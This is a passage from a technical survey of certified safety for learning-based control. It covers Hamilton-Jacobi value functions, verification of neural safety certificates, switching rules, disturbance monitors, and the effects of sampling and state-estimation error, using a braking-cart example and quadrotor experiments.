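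Akametalu and colleagues had considered this form in 2018 and rejected it, because discounting shrinks positive margins that lie far in the future, so the minimum tends to pick them. Over an unlimited horizon, the discounted margin of a cart parked 5 m from the wall decays towards zero, so its value is zero, as is the value of every other safe state. The boundary of the safe set is still correct, but unsafe states near it have values only slightly below zero. With the discount rate of 1 per second that El-Hajj and colleagues used, a cart 5.60 m from the wall at 4 m/s overruns by 11 cm but has a value of about −0.007 m. A network would need millimetre accuracy to distinguish this state from a safe one.

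The experiments don't show how much this matters. El-Hajj and colleagues trained small networks on two systems without disturbances, a point accelerating along a line and a car with three state variables steering around an obstacle. They report small errors and well-aligned zero levels but give no numbers. Only the car example tests the zero level, because the point can reach its target from anywhere. Their convergence proof covers the exact update, not the network fitted to it, and they leave open whether training converges to the right function.

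### Bounding the residual everywhere

A training loss averages over samples, so it says nothing definite about any one state. To regain a certificate, the engineer can bound the residual at *every* state and time instead. Suppose it never exceeds e₂, and the network's values at the final time are within e₁ of κ. With τ seconds to go, the network is then within

e = e₁ + e₂τ

of the true value. This follows from the comparison principle. Subtracting e from the network's output lowers it at the final time by at least its error there, and adds e₂ to its rate of change in t, which outweighs the worst residual. The result is a sub-solution, so it never exceeds V, and any state where the network gives e or more is safe for the horizon. The rounded ridge from the earlier example could not slip through, because its largest residual is 1 m/s. Over four seconds, that makes e at least 4 m, as large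 as the actual error.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this form and uses the program dReal to establish e₁ and e₂. dReal takes the network, the dynamics and the equation as formulas and searches for a state and time where the residual is too large. Because it works with a small numerical tolerance, it sometimes reports a violation that isn't real, but if it reports no violation, that proves none exists. If it finds a violation, training resumes with 10% of the samples near that point, and the search starts again. Computer scientists call this loop *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*.

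The paper's worked example models a point with a position and a speed, with no disturbance and a horizon of one second. The network has a single hidden layer of 16 units.

| Target for e | Training before the search | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | Proved |
| 0.27 | none | 22 s | Violation found |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Proved |
| 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | Proved |
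| 0.219 | none | 237 s | Violation found |

Further training could not reach 0.219, so the final bound was 0.243, after about three hours in total. That is a wide band, because the set in this example starts as the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.5, and adding 0.243 to the right-hand side increases its radius from 0.71 to 0.86. Finding a violation took minutes at most, while proving there was none took between 23 and 92 minutes.

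The possible error also grows with the horizon. If e₂ is 0.1 m/s for the cart, the network may be off by up to 29 cm over the 2.86-second stop and by up to a metre over ten seconds. The residual bound must also hold everywhere trajectories can go within the horizon, but the solver checks only a bounded region. The engineer therefore has to extend that region or discard starting states near its edge.

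Solanki and colleagues note that the formula also works with a residual bound estimated from samples. The result is then a useful estimate, but not a proof.

### Verifying a network for one controller

A network can be a valid certificate without approximating V closely, as long as it has the two properties from the first section. With a fixed backup controller, these properties reduce to two simple tests. Every state where the network's output is zero or more must lie in the constraint set, and from each such state the backup controller must reach, in one step, a state where the output is also zero or more. If both tests pass, the guarantee has no time limit, and no error accumulates over the horizon.

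Yang and colleagues published a training method of this kind in 2025, and *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) improves on it. Both methods use networks of *ReLU* units, which output either zero (off) or a linear function of their inputs (on). Once we know which units are on, the network is linear, so a mixed-integer linear programming solver can search all combinations for a violation. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units, which allow up to 2⁶⁴ on-off combinations, but the solver rules out most of them without checking each one individually.

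Since the search is slow, both methods first look for violations with faster techniques and call the solver only when those stop finding any. The 2025 method follows gradients from individual states to nearby violations, so it can miss violations elsewhere. Clement and colleagues train many randomized decision trees to separate violating states from the rest. The trees divide the state space into boxes, and the boxes they agree on should cover a chosen share of the violating volume, such as 95%. Training then draws states from those boxes. If the boxes miss some violations, the solver can still find them, so the proof doesn't depend on the trees.

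The table compares the methods' results, averaged over three random starts. The share certified is the fraction of states that the network accepts among those from which the backup controller avoided failure for 100 steps.

| System | State variables | Certified, 2025 method | Certified, with boxes | Time, 2025 method | Time, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% | 97% | 4 min | 2 min |
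| Unicycle | 3 | 94% | 95% | 97 min | 21 min |
| Small racing car | 4 | none | 62% | timed out | 29 min |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 46% | 45% | 139 min | 33 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49% | 70% | 133 min | 29 min |

The boxes clearly save time, though they helped less with the cart-pole, whose safe set has curved edges that boxes fit badly. (The spread in the baseline's times implies that some runs exceeded the stated limit of 150 minutes, so that limit can't have applied to whole runs.) The robot arm is the largest system, but its dynamics are linear. The largest nonlinear system has four variables, and the certificate covers less than half of the states from which the backup controller succeeds.

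The solver requires the dynamics to be a ReLU network too, so Clement and colleagues train one to imitate the system under its backup controller, and the proof applies to this model. Their safety theorem assumes that the network matches the real dynamics exactly throughout the certified set. They suggest adding a margin to account for the mismatch, but did not include one. The racing model also holds the width of the free corridor constant, so the proof doesn't cover a corridor that narrows as the car approaches an obstacle.

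The next test of the racing certificate used a more realistic simulation with a steering delay and disturbed measurements. The ordinary controller crashed in all five runs, and the backup controller alone crashed in four. When the certificate was used to choose between them, with emergency braking if the car left the certified set, there were no crashes. A real car also drove past six obstacles on a new track. These results are encouraging, but five runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence. The backup's four crashes also show that the certificate guarantees little once a car leaves the certified set or stops behaving like the model.

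### Testing on sampled states

For larger systems, engineers replace the search over all states with a test on random ones. Without disturbances, one simulation of the learned policy is enough to test each state. Feng and colleagues use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns the errors on a random sample into a bound for new cases. It produces a correction c, and the engineer accepts only states where the network's output exceeds c. With probability at least 1 − δ over the test samples, at most a fraction ε of the accepted states are unsafe.

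The sampling error δ therefore applies again, but it is easy to make negligible. Feng and colleagues set ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻¹⁶. If the engineer fixed c in advance and no test run failed, about 37,000 runs would be enough for those values.

The fraction ε is a bigger concern, because in high dimensions a small share of the volume can be a wide region. If the accepted set is a box with two state variables, a smaller box with 0.1% of its volume spans about 3% of the range of each variable. With 13 variables, it spans about 59% of each range. A set certified with ε = 0.1% may therefore contain a large connected region of failures rather than scattered failing states.

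The results below are for networks trained on a single graphics card. The last two columns give the volume of the set that passed the test, as a percentage.

| System | State variables | Training time with labels | Residual only | Residual and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a thrust setting | 0.1 h | 0 | 24.6 |
| Racing car | 7 | 5.0 h | 0 | 76.1 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 3.0 h | 71.3 | 93.7 |
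| Publisher and subscribers | 40 | 2.8 h | 38.2 | 97.1 |

For the drone, the true safe set fills 26.2% of the space, so the verified set recovers nearly all of it. The percentages for the car are harder to interpret, because a rival method scores 167, which can't be a percentage of the state space. The quadrotor's obstacle fills only 3% of the space, so a method can score highly while making serious mistakes near the obstacle.

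The 40-variable system is simpler than its size suggests because one variable, the publisher, influences each of the 39 others, and those don't influence one another. The problem therefore splits into parts with two variables each, which is how Feng and colleagues obtained the exact answer for comparison. The task here was to reach a target, so the percentage refers to the set of states that can reach it. Training time depended more on the difficulty of the problem than on the number of variables, and the racing car took longest.

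The horizon was 1.2 seconds for the drone and one second for every other system. Feng and colleagues say that safety problems usually settle over short horizons, but this has to be checked for each system. After one second of full braking from 4 m/s, the cart would still be moving at 2.6 m/s under the worst push, so a one-second certificate would not show whether it can stop before the wall.

They also used the racing car's value function to correct a controller trained by imitation. On its own, that controller crashed in all 30 runs, after 36 m on average. With the correction, it drove for 25 seconds without crashing in every run and covered 187 m on average. If the runs were independent, this rules out a crash rate above about 10% for the corrected controller at 95% confidence.

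Smith and colleagues use their scenario bound, described in the previous section, to compute a coarse safe set before the flight. A local test then recovers some of the states that set left out. When the drone is outside the coarse set, the program draws a ball around the nearest point on the set's boundary and simulates the learned policy from random states inside the ball. If any run fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude that run's starting state and repeats the test with new samples. If none fails, the drone may follow the learned policy inside the ball.

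Smith and colleagues prove the guarantee only for the final batch of samples and leave extending it to the whole loop to future work. Since each attempt uses fresh samples, the chance of wrongly accepting a ball in any of M attempts is at most M times the chance for one attempt, or at most 1% for ten attempts at δ = 0.001. This bound does not solve the volume problem. With twelve state variables, a concentric ball with 82% of the radius contains only 10% of the volume, so at ε = 0.1 the guarantee would still hold if every state in that inner ball failed.

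### How much each guarantee covers

Ganai and colleagues' survey lists learned methods tested with up to 10 state variables when a model of the dynamics was available, and up to 112 when it was not. Training worked well enough at these sizes to be reported, but the systems with a guarantee are much smaller, and the guarantee weakens as the number of state variables grows.

| Method | Largest system | What the guarantee covers |
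|---|---|---|
| Solanki and colleagues, residual bound | 2 variables | Every state in the region, for one second, with V known to within 0.243 |
| Clement and colleagues, verified network | 6 variables | Every accepted state, without a time limit, for one backup controller on a learned model |
| Smith and colleagues, scenario test | 12 variables | 90% of sampled states, subject to the gap in the proof described earlier |
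| Feng and colleagues, conformal test | 13 variables, or 40 if the system splits | 99.9% of the accepted volume, for about a second |

A grid remains competitive in the first two rows. It handles two variables in a fraction of a second and four in minutes or less, and it can allow for worst-case disturbances. A numerical grid solution isn't a proof either, but the engineer can check whether it is a sub-solution. Networks become the better option with more variables, where proofs about them are also hardest to get.

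### Putting the disturbance back

None of the examples in the table includes a worst-case disturbance. The theory of Solanki and colleagues allows for one, with little extra work when the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly. For the cart, the disturbance adds the term −W·|∂V/∂v| to the Hamiltonian. For a verified network, the one-step test has to hold for every disturbance in the set, which gives the solver more variables to search over.

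Disturbances cause the most difficulty for sampling tests. A successful run shows only that the policy works under the disturbance used in that run, so the engineer has to find the worst disturbance for each sampled state. Feng and colleagues call the extension to disturbances a non-trivial challenge and leave it to future work.

In reinforcement learning, the natural change is to replace the maximum over actions by a maximum over actions of the minimum over disturbances. The update is still a contraction, and Akametalu and colleagues included an opposing disturbance in their formulation from the start. They also note that a contraction makes *policy iteration* available, which alternates between two steps:

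1. *Evaluate.* Fix the control policy and compute its value against the worst disturbance.
2. *Improve.* In each state, switch to the action with the best worst-case next value.

Suppose the cart's first policy brakes at only 1 m/s². With W = 0.6 and no discounting, the cart needs 20 m to stop from 4 m/s. The policy's value falls as speed rises, so the improvement step selects full braking for a moving cart, and the next evaluation gives a stopping distance of 5.71 m. If evaluation and improvement are both exact, the value never falls from one round to the next, so every intermediate policy has a valid safe set.

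With neural networks, the evaluation step usually relies on a second policy, the *adversary*, which is trained to cause failures. An adversary that hasn't found the worst disturbance makes the controller look safer than it is. Suppose training stalls when the adversary pushes the cart at 0.4 m/s², although the disturbance set allows 0.6. At 4 m/s, the learned safe set then starts 5.00 m from the wall. A cart 5.2 m away at that speed would pass the check and avoid the wall under every disturbance the adversary applied in training, but it would hit the wall under a steady push of 0.6 m/s².

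## Running a learning policy inside the certified set

A safe set protects a learner only if the system enforces it while the learner acts. The *switching rule* does this by checking the value function V at the current state. If V is above zero, the system applies the learned policy's action. Otherwise it applies the safe control, which makes V rise as fast as possible against the worst allowed disturbance. With W = 0.6, the learner can apply any action to the cart while x is larger than v²/2.8, and the system brakes fully otherwise.

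### Why the rule works for any learner

Suppose a run starts in the safe set and later leaves it. The state and V both change continuously, so there is a last moment at which V was zero before it turned negative. From that moment on, V is never positive, so the rule applies the safe control. But the safe control keeps a state with V = 0 in the safe set under every disturbance in the disturbance set, so the run can't have left it.

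This proof holds for any learned policy, even one that is random, badly trained or updated during a run. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) therefore treat the learning algorithm as interchangeable in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. The proof guarantees only safety, however, and a poor learner may be overridden so often that it never completes its task.

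The proof also assumes that the rule acts the instant V reaches zero, but a computer checks V only at intervals. The quadrotor in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* updated its altitude control 30 times a second. If the cart's computer checks V at the same rate, and the learner accelerates while the cart is moving at 4 m/s just inside the boundary with the full push acting, V will have fallen to −0.39 m by the next check, and full braking may no longer be enough. An engineer can avoid this by switching at V = 0.39 m for speeds up to 4 m/s, or by checking the state that the next action would lead to.

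### Learning on real and simulated machines

Gillula and Tomlin's first system, from 2012, was a quadrotor that followed a ground vehicle. Gillula (2013), in *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, describes the task as keeping the vehicle in the quadrotor's field of view at all times while learning a model of the vehicle's motion. Losing sight of the vehicle counted as failure, and the vehicle's unknown but bounded motion was the disturbance. A wrong prediction could worsen the quadrotor's tracking, but the safe set allowed for every motion within the bound. Gillula reports that the examples, which also included a simulated pendulum, demonstrated robustness to errors in the learning algorithm.

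A fixed disturbance bound has to cover everything the engineer doesn't know at the start. In the iterated version, Gillula and Tomlin let the bound vary with the state, learned it from flight data, and recomputed the safe set periodically while a reinforcement learner trained an altitude controller. On the real quadrotor, the learned controller outperformed their hand-tuned one while maintaining safety. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* argues that this version had no principled way to handle outliers and measurement noise, or to estimate the disturbance at states the quadrotor had not visited. It addresses these problems with Gaussian process bands.

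The table gives the set-ups of the later experiments.

| Experiment | State variables | Disturbance set | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 paper, simulated cart-pole | 4 | ±5 N | 100 s |
| 2014 paper, quadrotor | 3 | A wide fixed bound, then a learned band of ±2σ | 60 s per flight |
| Fisac and colleagues, untrained quadrotor | 2 | ±1.5 m/s² | Rough tracking after 60 s |
| Fisac and colleagues, quadrotor with relearned bounds | 2 | ±1.5 m/s², then a learned 95% band | First updates after 10 s and 20 s of data |
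| Fisac and colleagues, quadrotor and fan | 2 | ±2 m/s² | Fan on after about 45 s |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, simulated pendulum | 2 | A learned band of ±2σ | 50 measurements |

The cart-pole simulation tested a way of reducing overrides, described below. The cart had to swing its pole upright and balance it at a chosen point on a one-metre track, using a thrust of up to 25 N in either direction. The 2014 quadrotor flights tested the safety method more than the learner. Their reference trajectory was designed to head for the floor and the ceiling, so the safe control had to intervene.

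Fisac and colleagues gave the learner a harder task. Their quadrotor started in mid-air with all its policy weights set to zero, and had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m. The learner used *policy gradient*, which adjusts a policy's weights in the direction that should improve its performance. The untrained policy commanded no thrust, so the quadrotor fell. At the boundary of the safe set, the safe control applied full thrust and brought the quadrotor to a hover just above the floor. After about 40 seconds, the learner could make the quadrotor climb towards its target. The quadrotor never crashed, and after 60 seconds it roughly tracked the target, with the safe control intervening only during steep descents.

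This is strong evidence that the rule can work even with a very poor policy, but the proof may not have covered the whole flight. The 2014 model of the same type of quadrotor included a rotor lag with a time constant of 0.15 s, which the two-variable model leaves out. If the rotors started from rest with that lag, thrust would still be about 60% below its maximum 0.15 s after the override. Full thrust has to exceed gravity, so the shortfall would be at least 5.9 m/s², well above the assumed bound of 1.5 m/s². The bound was probably large enough at other times to make up for this.

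Berkenkamp and colleagues certify the learned policy itself. The energy-like quantity in their check, described earlier, is a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. The certified region contains the states where this function is at most some level c. If an exploratory action might take the function above c, the current certified policy acts instead, serving as the backup controller.

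A new policy doesn't have to be checked in real time, because the learner can keep using the previous certified policy while it waits. The method needs a stabilizing policy to start from, so it could not have started with the untrained quadrotor. The simulated pendulum test described earlier included no obstacles or other limits on the state.

Li and Bastani cite this paper, the 2012 tracking paper and the 2014 paper as their three examples of thresholding. The label fits the 2014 paper, which truncates a normal distribution at two standard deviations, and the pendulum experiment, which did much the same. It fits the tracking problem less well, because Gillula describes a bound on the vehicle's motion rather than a truncated distribution.

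All these systems are small. Of the six safe reinforcement learning methods in the main table of Ganai and colleagues, only those from the 2014 paper and from Fisac and colleagues considered worst-case disturbances, and they did so with at most four state variables. The 2026 tests on real cars by Dallas and colleagues and by Clement and colleagues, described in earlier sections, used a driver or an ordinary controller, so they don't show how well the approach protects a policy that is still learning.

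### Monitoring the disturbance during a run

The switching rule relies on the disturbance band, which may be wrong. The 2014 paper therefore adds a monitor. At each moment, it takes a new disturbance reading d, in the same way as the readings used to fit the band. If the band runs from μ − mσ to μ + mσ, the *normalized margin* of the reading is

ρ = 1 − |d − μ| / (mσ).

The margin is 1 in the middle of the band, 0 at its edge and negative outside. The system also stores a level c, which starts at zero, and applies two rules:

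1. If ρ is at or below a threshold, raise c to the current value of V, unless c is already higher.
2. Let the learner act only while V is above c. Otherwise, apply the safe control.

A suspicious reading thus shrinks the operating region to the states at least as safe as the current one. The region can shrink further but cannot grow until the engineer computes a new band and safe set. *Provably Correct Learning* (Akametalu, 2017) describes this as choosing among infinitely many candidate unsafe sets. The system starts with the smallest one and expands it to include the current state whenever it detects an inaccuracy.

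In the quadrotor flights, the threshold was 0.1 and the band extended 2σ on either side of the mean, so a reading 1.8σ away was enough to shrink the region. Even if the model is correct, the disturbance is at least that far from the mean at about 7% of states. A higher threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

The paper proves that the monitor keeps the system safe under one condition. Whenever the margin at a state z is positive but below the threshold, there must be a level s between 0 and V(z) such that the band contains the true disturbance at *every* state where V = s. Since the alarm raises c to at least V(z), the safe control acts whenever V falls to s. The band is correct there, so the disturbance can't push V below s, even if the band is wrong everywhere else.

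The ordinary switching rule requires the band to be correct on the outer boundary, V = 0. With the monitor, the band can be correct on any inner level set instead, provided the alarm comes before the system crosses that set. But the system can't check during a run whether the band is correct on the whole level set, because it measures the disturbance only at the states it visits.

The rough-floor example from an earlier section shows how much the timing matters. The engineer has certified the cart for W = 0.6, but the push reaches 0.8 m/s² within 3 m of the wall. Just outside the rough part, 3.2 m from the wall, the push is 0.55 m/s², which gives a margin of 0.08 and triggers the alarm. The learner's proposed action at this point is to coast.

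| Speed at the alarm | V | Does the proof apply? | With the monitor | Without the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s | 3.03 m | Yes | Stops 3.0 m from the wall | Hits the wall at 0.7 m/s |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.77 m | No | Stops 1.6 m from the wall | Hits the wall at 0.9 m/s |
| 2.99 m/s | 0.01 m | No | Hits the wall at 1.1 m/s | Hits the wall at 1.1 m/s |

At 0.7 m/s, V is above 3 m, and the level set V = 3.01 m lies entirely on the smooth floor, so the condition holds. At 2 m/s, every level set the proof could use includes states on the rough floor. Early braking still saves the cart, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. In the last row, the alarm makes no difference because the brakes would have come on almost immediately without it.

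### Flights with a wrong model

The 2014 team ran two tests of the monitor on the real quadrotor. In the first, they fitted a Gaussian process to data from a cautious flight and computed a new safe set, which turned out to be too large. Five seconds into the next flight, a reading came close to the edge of the band and the operating region shrank. This happened several times, and the quadrotor stayed within the reduced region. A third safe set, computed after that flight, lay between the cautious one and the oversized one.

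The second test started with a disturbance bound ten times smaller than the cautious one and included flights with and without the monitor. The reference trajectory was not designed to leave the constraint set this time. Without the monitor, the quadrotor left the computed safe set several times and hit the ground twice. With the monitor, the first readings were already outside the band, and the operating region shrank until the quadrotor reached the state with the highest computed value. The quadrotor stayed safe and collected enough data to compute a usable new set.

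The proof does not explain this success, since it requires a level set on which the band is correct, and the authors describe the model as wrong everywhere. The safe control worked because pushing towards the highest value of V was still sensible, even with wrong numbers. However, the quadrotor had to abandon its task until the new set was ready.

Fisac and colleagues replaced the margin with a probability. After each reading, they update the Gaussian process and calculate how likely it is that the disturbance at the current state lies in the band used for the safe set. If this *local confidence* falls below a threshold, the system switches to the safe control. Unlike the 2014 rule, this one lets the learner resume as soon as confidence is back above the threshold, provided V is above zero.

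On the cart's uneven floor, the band 2 m from the wall has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.30 m/s², so a 95% band runs from −0.59 to 0.59. Suppose the cart takes one reading there, with measurement noise of 0.1 m/s². A reading of 0.30 raises the confidence above 99.9%, because the disturbance is now known to lie well inside the band. A reading of 0.55 lowers it to 84%. (In the flights, the team kept the old standard deviation for simplicity, which is more cautious. The confidence then can't rise above its initial 95%, and a reading of 0.55 lowers it to 62%.)

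Because local confidence doesn't cover the states ahead, Fisac and colleagues also define a *global confidence*, the probability that the band is correct on at least one whole level set between V = 0 and the current state. If the safe control takes over when this falls to, say, 90%, the system has at least a 90% chance of staying safe for all time, according to the model. But the calculation has to consider many states at once, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25, too few to cover even one level set in detail. The flights therefore used local confidence.

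One flight repeated the 2014 relearning test during continuous operation. After the quadrotor had collected 10 seconds of data, the computer took about 2 seconds to compute a new safe set, which was too large. The monitor intervened several times near the floor. After 20 seconds of data, the next set was smaller, and the monitor did not intervene again.

In the last experiment, a quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down trajectory with a bound of ±2 m/s², which was ample in still air. After about 45 seconds, the team switched on a floor fan that blew at the quadrotor from the side and slightly upwards. Without the monitor, the quadrotor repeatedly hit the ground. With it, the safe control took over near the floor, and the quadrotor avoided the windy region for the rest of the flight.

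These comparisons show that monitoring can prevent a crash when the disturbance bound is wrong, but not how often it will. The fan was a favorable test for the monitor because its effect grew as the quadrotor descended, so the readings changed before it was in serious danger. A sudden gust near the floor would have given less warning, as in the last row of the cart table.

### Room to explore

A wider disturbance set protects against more disturbances but leaves the learner fewer states to explore. Five metres from the wall, the cart can approach at up to 4.47 m/s if W = 0, 3.74 m/s if W = 0.6, and 2.24 m/s if W = 1.5. *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Akametalu, 2018) gives the example of a car nearing a traffic light. If the analysis assumes far more drag than the car experiences, the car may brake when it doesn't need to and take longer to arrive.

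Relearning the bound gives the learner more room, and the faster recomputation methods of Herbert and colleagues shorten the wait for each new set. But in both quadrotor studies, the first relearned set was too large because the Gaussian process had seen too few data. An engineer who relearns the bound during operation therefore needs a monitor as well. The exploration strategy also matters, because a learner that stays in familiar states collects little information about the others, and their bands remain wide. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead send the system to the state and action with the widest confidence interval among those they can certify as safe. They prove that this eventually explores nearly as much as a learner that started with an accurate model of the safe region.

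### Overrides and the learner's data

At the boundary of the safe set, the system can switch rapidly between the learner and the safe control, which is called *chattering*. Suppose the cart's learner always coasts, nothing pushes the cart, and the safe set assumes W = 0.6. When V reaches zero, the brakes come on. Since there is no push, braking raises V slightly, and the learner resumes coasting, which lowers V again. The cart brakes about 70% of the time, in short bursts, and its average deceleration is 1.4 m/s². Fisac and colleagues saw similar chattering when their untrained quadrotor hovered near the floor.

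Overrides also distort learning. An *on-policy* algorithm improves a policy using data that the same policy generated, but while the safe control is acting, the data come from a different policy. In the cart example, the bursts of braking stop the cart right in front of the wall. If the learner is rewarded for parking close to the wall, it receives a high reward for a policy that would have hit the wall at 4 m/s without the overrides.

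The quadrotor learned by policy gradient, an on-policy method, and Fisac and colleagues say that frequent overrides slowed its learning. It learned faster once it could stay away from the boundary for longer. Overrides would slow an *off-policy* algorithm less, because it can learn from another controller's actions, as long as it records the action that the system actually took.

The 2014 paper's remedy is to make the learner avoid the boundary. It adds the term

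−γ log(V − c)

to the cost that the learner tries to minimize, where γ is a weight and c is the monitor's level. The term changes little deep inside the operating region and grows without limit near its edge. With γ = 1, moving a centimetre closer to the edge adds about 0.01 to the cost at a distance of 1 m, but about 0.1 at a distance of 10 cm.

In a test on the simulated cart-pole with γ = 0.002, the version with the extra term learned to swing up sooner, and the safe control intervened less. The paper compares only one 100-second run of each version, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Both versions also had some help, because the policy could use the cart's absolute position to steer away from the ends of the track.

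Berkenkamp and colleagues similarly train with a penalty that rises as the worst-case change in the Lyapunov function gets closer to violating the safety condition, so the learner favours policies that are easier to certify. A separate check still decides whether a policy is safe, so a badly chosen penalty can slow learning but does not weaken the certificate.

Fisac and colleagues note that it is enough to replace the learner's action with the nearest one that keeps V from falling under any disturbance in the band, rather than with the full safe control. For a cart standing at the wall, that means pushing back at 0.6 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². This disturbs the learner less, but they preferred the full safe control because it raises V as much as possible, which helps if the model is wrong. For a cart moving towards the wall at the boundary, the two methods are identical, because only full braking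 keeps V from falling.

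## Checking a certificate before relying on it

An engineer often receives a certified safe set as a table of values or a trained network, and has to decide whether its proof applies to the real machine. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) ties the value function to specified dynamics, actuation limits, constraints and disturbance assumptions. A reviewer needs all of these in writing, along with the horizon, numerical error, control rate and accuracy of the measured state.

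The table lists the entries for the cart's certificate and the symptom that a test would show if an entry were missing or wrong.

| Item | Entry for the cart | Symptom in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with actuator limits | The equations of motion, with brakes that reach 2 m/s² at once | V drops at the start of every override, even when nothing pushes the cart |
| Constraint set | Front bumper short of the wall | Contact while V is above zero |
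| Disturbance set and its coverage | Pushes from −0.6 to 0.6 m/s², with the chance of a larger one | V falls under full brakes, and the push calculated from the motion exceeds 0.6 m/s² |
| Horizon | Unlimited | Failures only in runs longer than the horizon |
| Numerical error | None, because the formula is exact | Failures near the boundary or at narrow obstacles, even in a simulation of the certificate's own model |
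| Control rate | Continuous checks | V is above zero at one check and well below it at the next |
| State accuracy | Exact position and speed | V calculated from an outside measurement is lower than V in the log |

A low control rate and state estimation error can produce similar symptoms. An engineer can tell them apart by rerunning the failing case in simulation with one condition made ideal at a time. If the failure disappears when the simulated switch checks every millisecond, the control rate is the cause. If it disappears when the controller receives the true state, the cause is estimation error.

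A correct proof can also rely on a definition of safety that allows the failure the user wants to prevent. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives formal proofs for several definitions of safety. Under *passive safety*, the robot must never be to blame for a collision, but it may stop where an oncoming vehicle can no longer avoid hitting it. *Passive friendly safety* rules this out, but the proof then needs a lower bound on the other vehicle's braking power and an upper bound on its reaction time.

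The horizon is easy to overlook because its effect won't show up in short tests. In the earlier example, the cart counted as safe over a two-second horizon but could hit the wall after 2.3 seconds.

### The time between checks

At 4 m/s with W = 0.6, the certificate requires 5.71 m. Suppose the switch checks the state every 0.1 s and the learner may accelerate at 2 m/s² until the next check. With the full push, the cart gains speed at 2.6 m/s². In 0.1 s it covers 0.41 m and reaches 4.26 m/s, and it then needs another 6.48 m to stop. The required distance is therefore 6.89 m.

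Checking 100 times a second reduces this to 5.83 m. If the brakes respond 0.1 s after the command, the learner's acceleration can last 0.2 s, and the cart needs 8.15 m.

A test can easily miss this problem. If the learner accelerates from 5.72 m just after a check, the cart hits the wall at 1.8 m/s under the full push. But with no push it stops 0.90 m short of the wall, and it stops in time under any steady push up to 0.3 m/s².

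The switch can be less conservative if it takes the learner's proposed action into account. With checks every 0.1 s, the required distance is 6.29 m if the learner proposes coasting until the next check, but still 5.71 m if it proposes full braking.

Researchers have studied the same gap for control barrier functions. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out that the continuous-time condition assumes the computer calculates and applies the control continuously. It redefines the safe set for a backup controller that holds each command until the next update. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a short enough sampling time keeps the system inside an *expanded* set, which allows some violations of the original one. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead adds a margin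 that depends on the sampling period, so that the original constraint also holds between samples. A reviewer should check which kind of guarantee a certificate offers, because an expanded version of the cart's safe set could extend through the wall.

### Errors in the measured state

Suppose the sensors measure position to within 0.2 m and speed to within 0.1 m/s. A speed reading of 4 m/s may mean 4.1 m/s, which requires 6.00 m, and the cart may be 0.2 m closer than it appears. The measured distance must therefore be at least 6.20 m, even if the switch acts without delay. At 4 m/s the speed error adds 29 cm, more than the 20 cm from the position error, but at 1 m/s it adds less than 8 cm.

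*Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) handles estimation error and sampling together by bounding the true state over the whole sampling period. In the worst case, the cart starts 0.2 m closer and 0.1 m/s faster than the reading, and the learner then accelerates for 0.1 s. The required reading is therefore 7.41 m, which is 1.70 m more than the original certificate requires.

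Padding the boundary works for the cart because the safe control is always full braking. Padding is harder when the controller's actions depend on the state estimate. Ganai and colleagues restrict their survey to fully observable systems, and the standard Hamilton-Jacobi equation assumes the controller chooses its action from the true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) verifies a fixed controller that receives only an estimate of the state.

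They join the sensor, the estimator and the controller into one closed loop. If the estimate is z + e, where e is a bounded error, the controller applies π(z + e) and the system follows

z' = f(z, π(z + e), w).

Only the disturbance w and the error e remain free, and both act as adversaries:

H = min over w and e of ∇V·f(z, π(z + e), w).

The rest of the computation is the same as for any fixed policy. For example, a cart might coast until its estimated distance from the wall falls to 6 m and then brake fully. It starts 6.2 m from the wall at 4 m/s, with W = 0.6. With perfect sensors, it stops 20 cm from the wall. With a position error of up to 0.2 m, it may not brake until it is 5.8 m away. It then needs 5.89 m to stop, so it can hit the wall.

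For a simple controller, the engineer can find the worst error exactly. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits on the controls the network might output for estimates near z, and let the adversary choose any control within those limits. This can only lower H, so the resulting safe set may be too small but not too large, apart from numerical error. The same method also covers the switching rule if the adversary chooses the learner's action wherever the estimate might allow the learner to act, and the computation then doesn't have to be repeated when the policy changes.

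The first test was an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A neural network estimated its sideways position and heading from images taken by a wing-mounted camera, and a simple formula turned these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft failed if it left the runway, which extended 10 m either side of the centre line. To set the error limits, the team measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and chose limits that contained a given share of those errors. Each value function covered 20 seconds and took at most 2 seconds to compute on a grid of about a million points.

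The proof held for an aircraft starting on the centre line until the limits covered 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7%, the original controller was no longer safe, but other settings of its two gains were. Some settings failed because the controller responded too strongly to sideways position, so the aircraft overcorrected when its position estimate was wrong. Others failed because it responded too strongly to heading, so the aircraft could drift off the runway while appearing aligned.

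Coverage of 99.68% per image can be much lower over a whole run. If the camera took ten images a second and the errors were independent, a run of 200 images would have a 47% chance of including at least one error outside the limits. One such error might do little harm, but the proof doesn't cover it. The images also came from a simulator, so the limits may be too narrow for a real runway.

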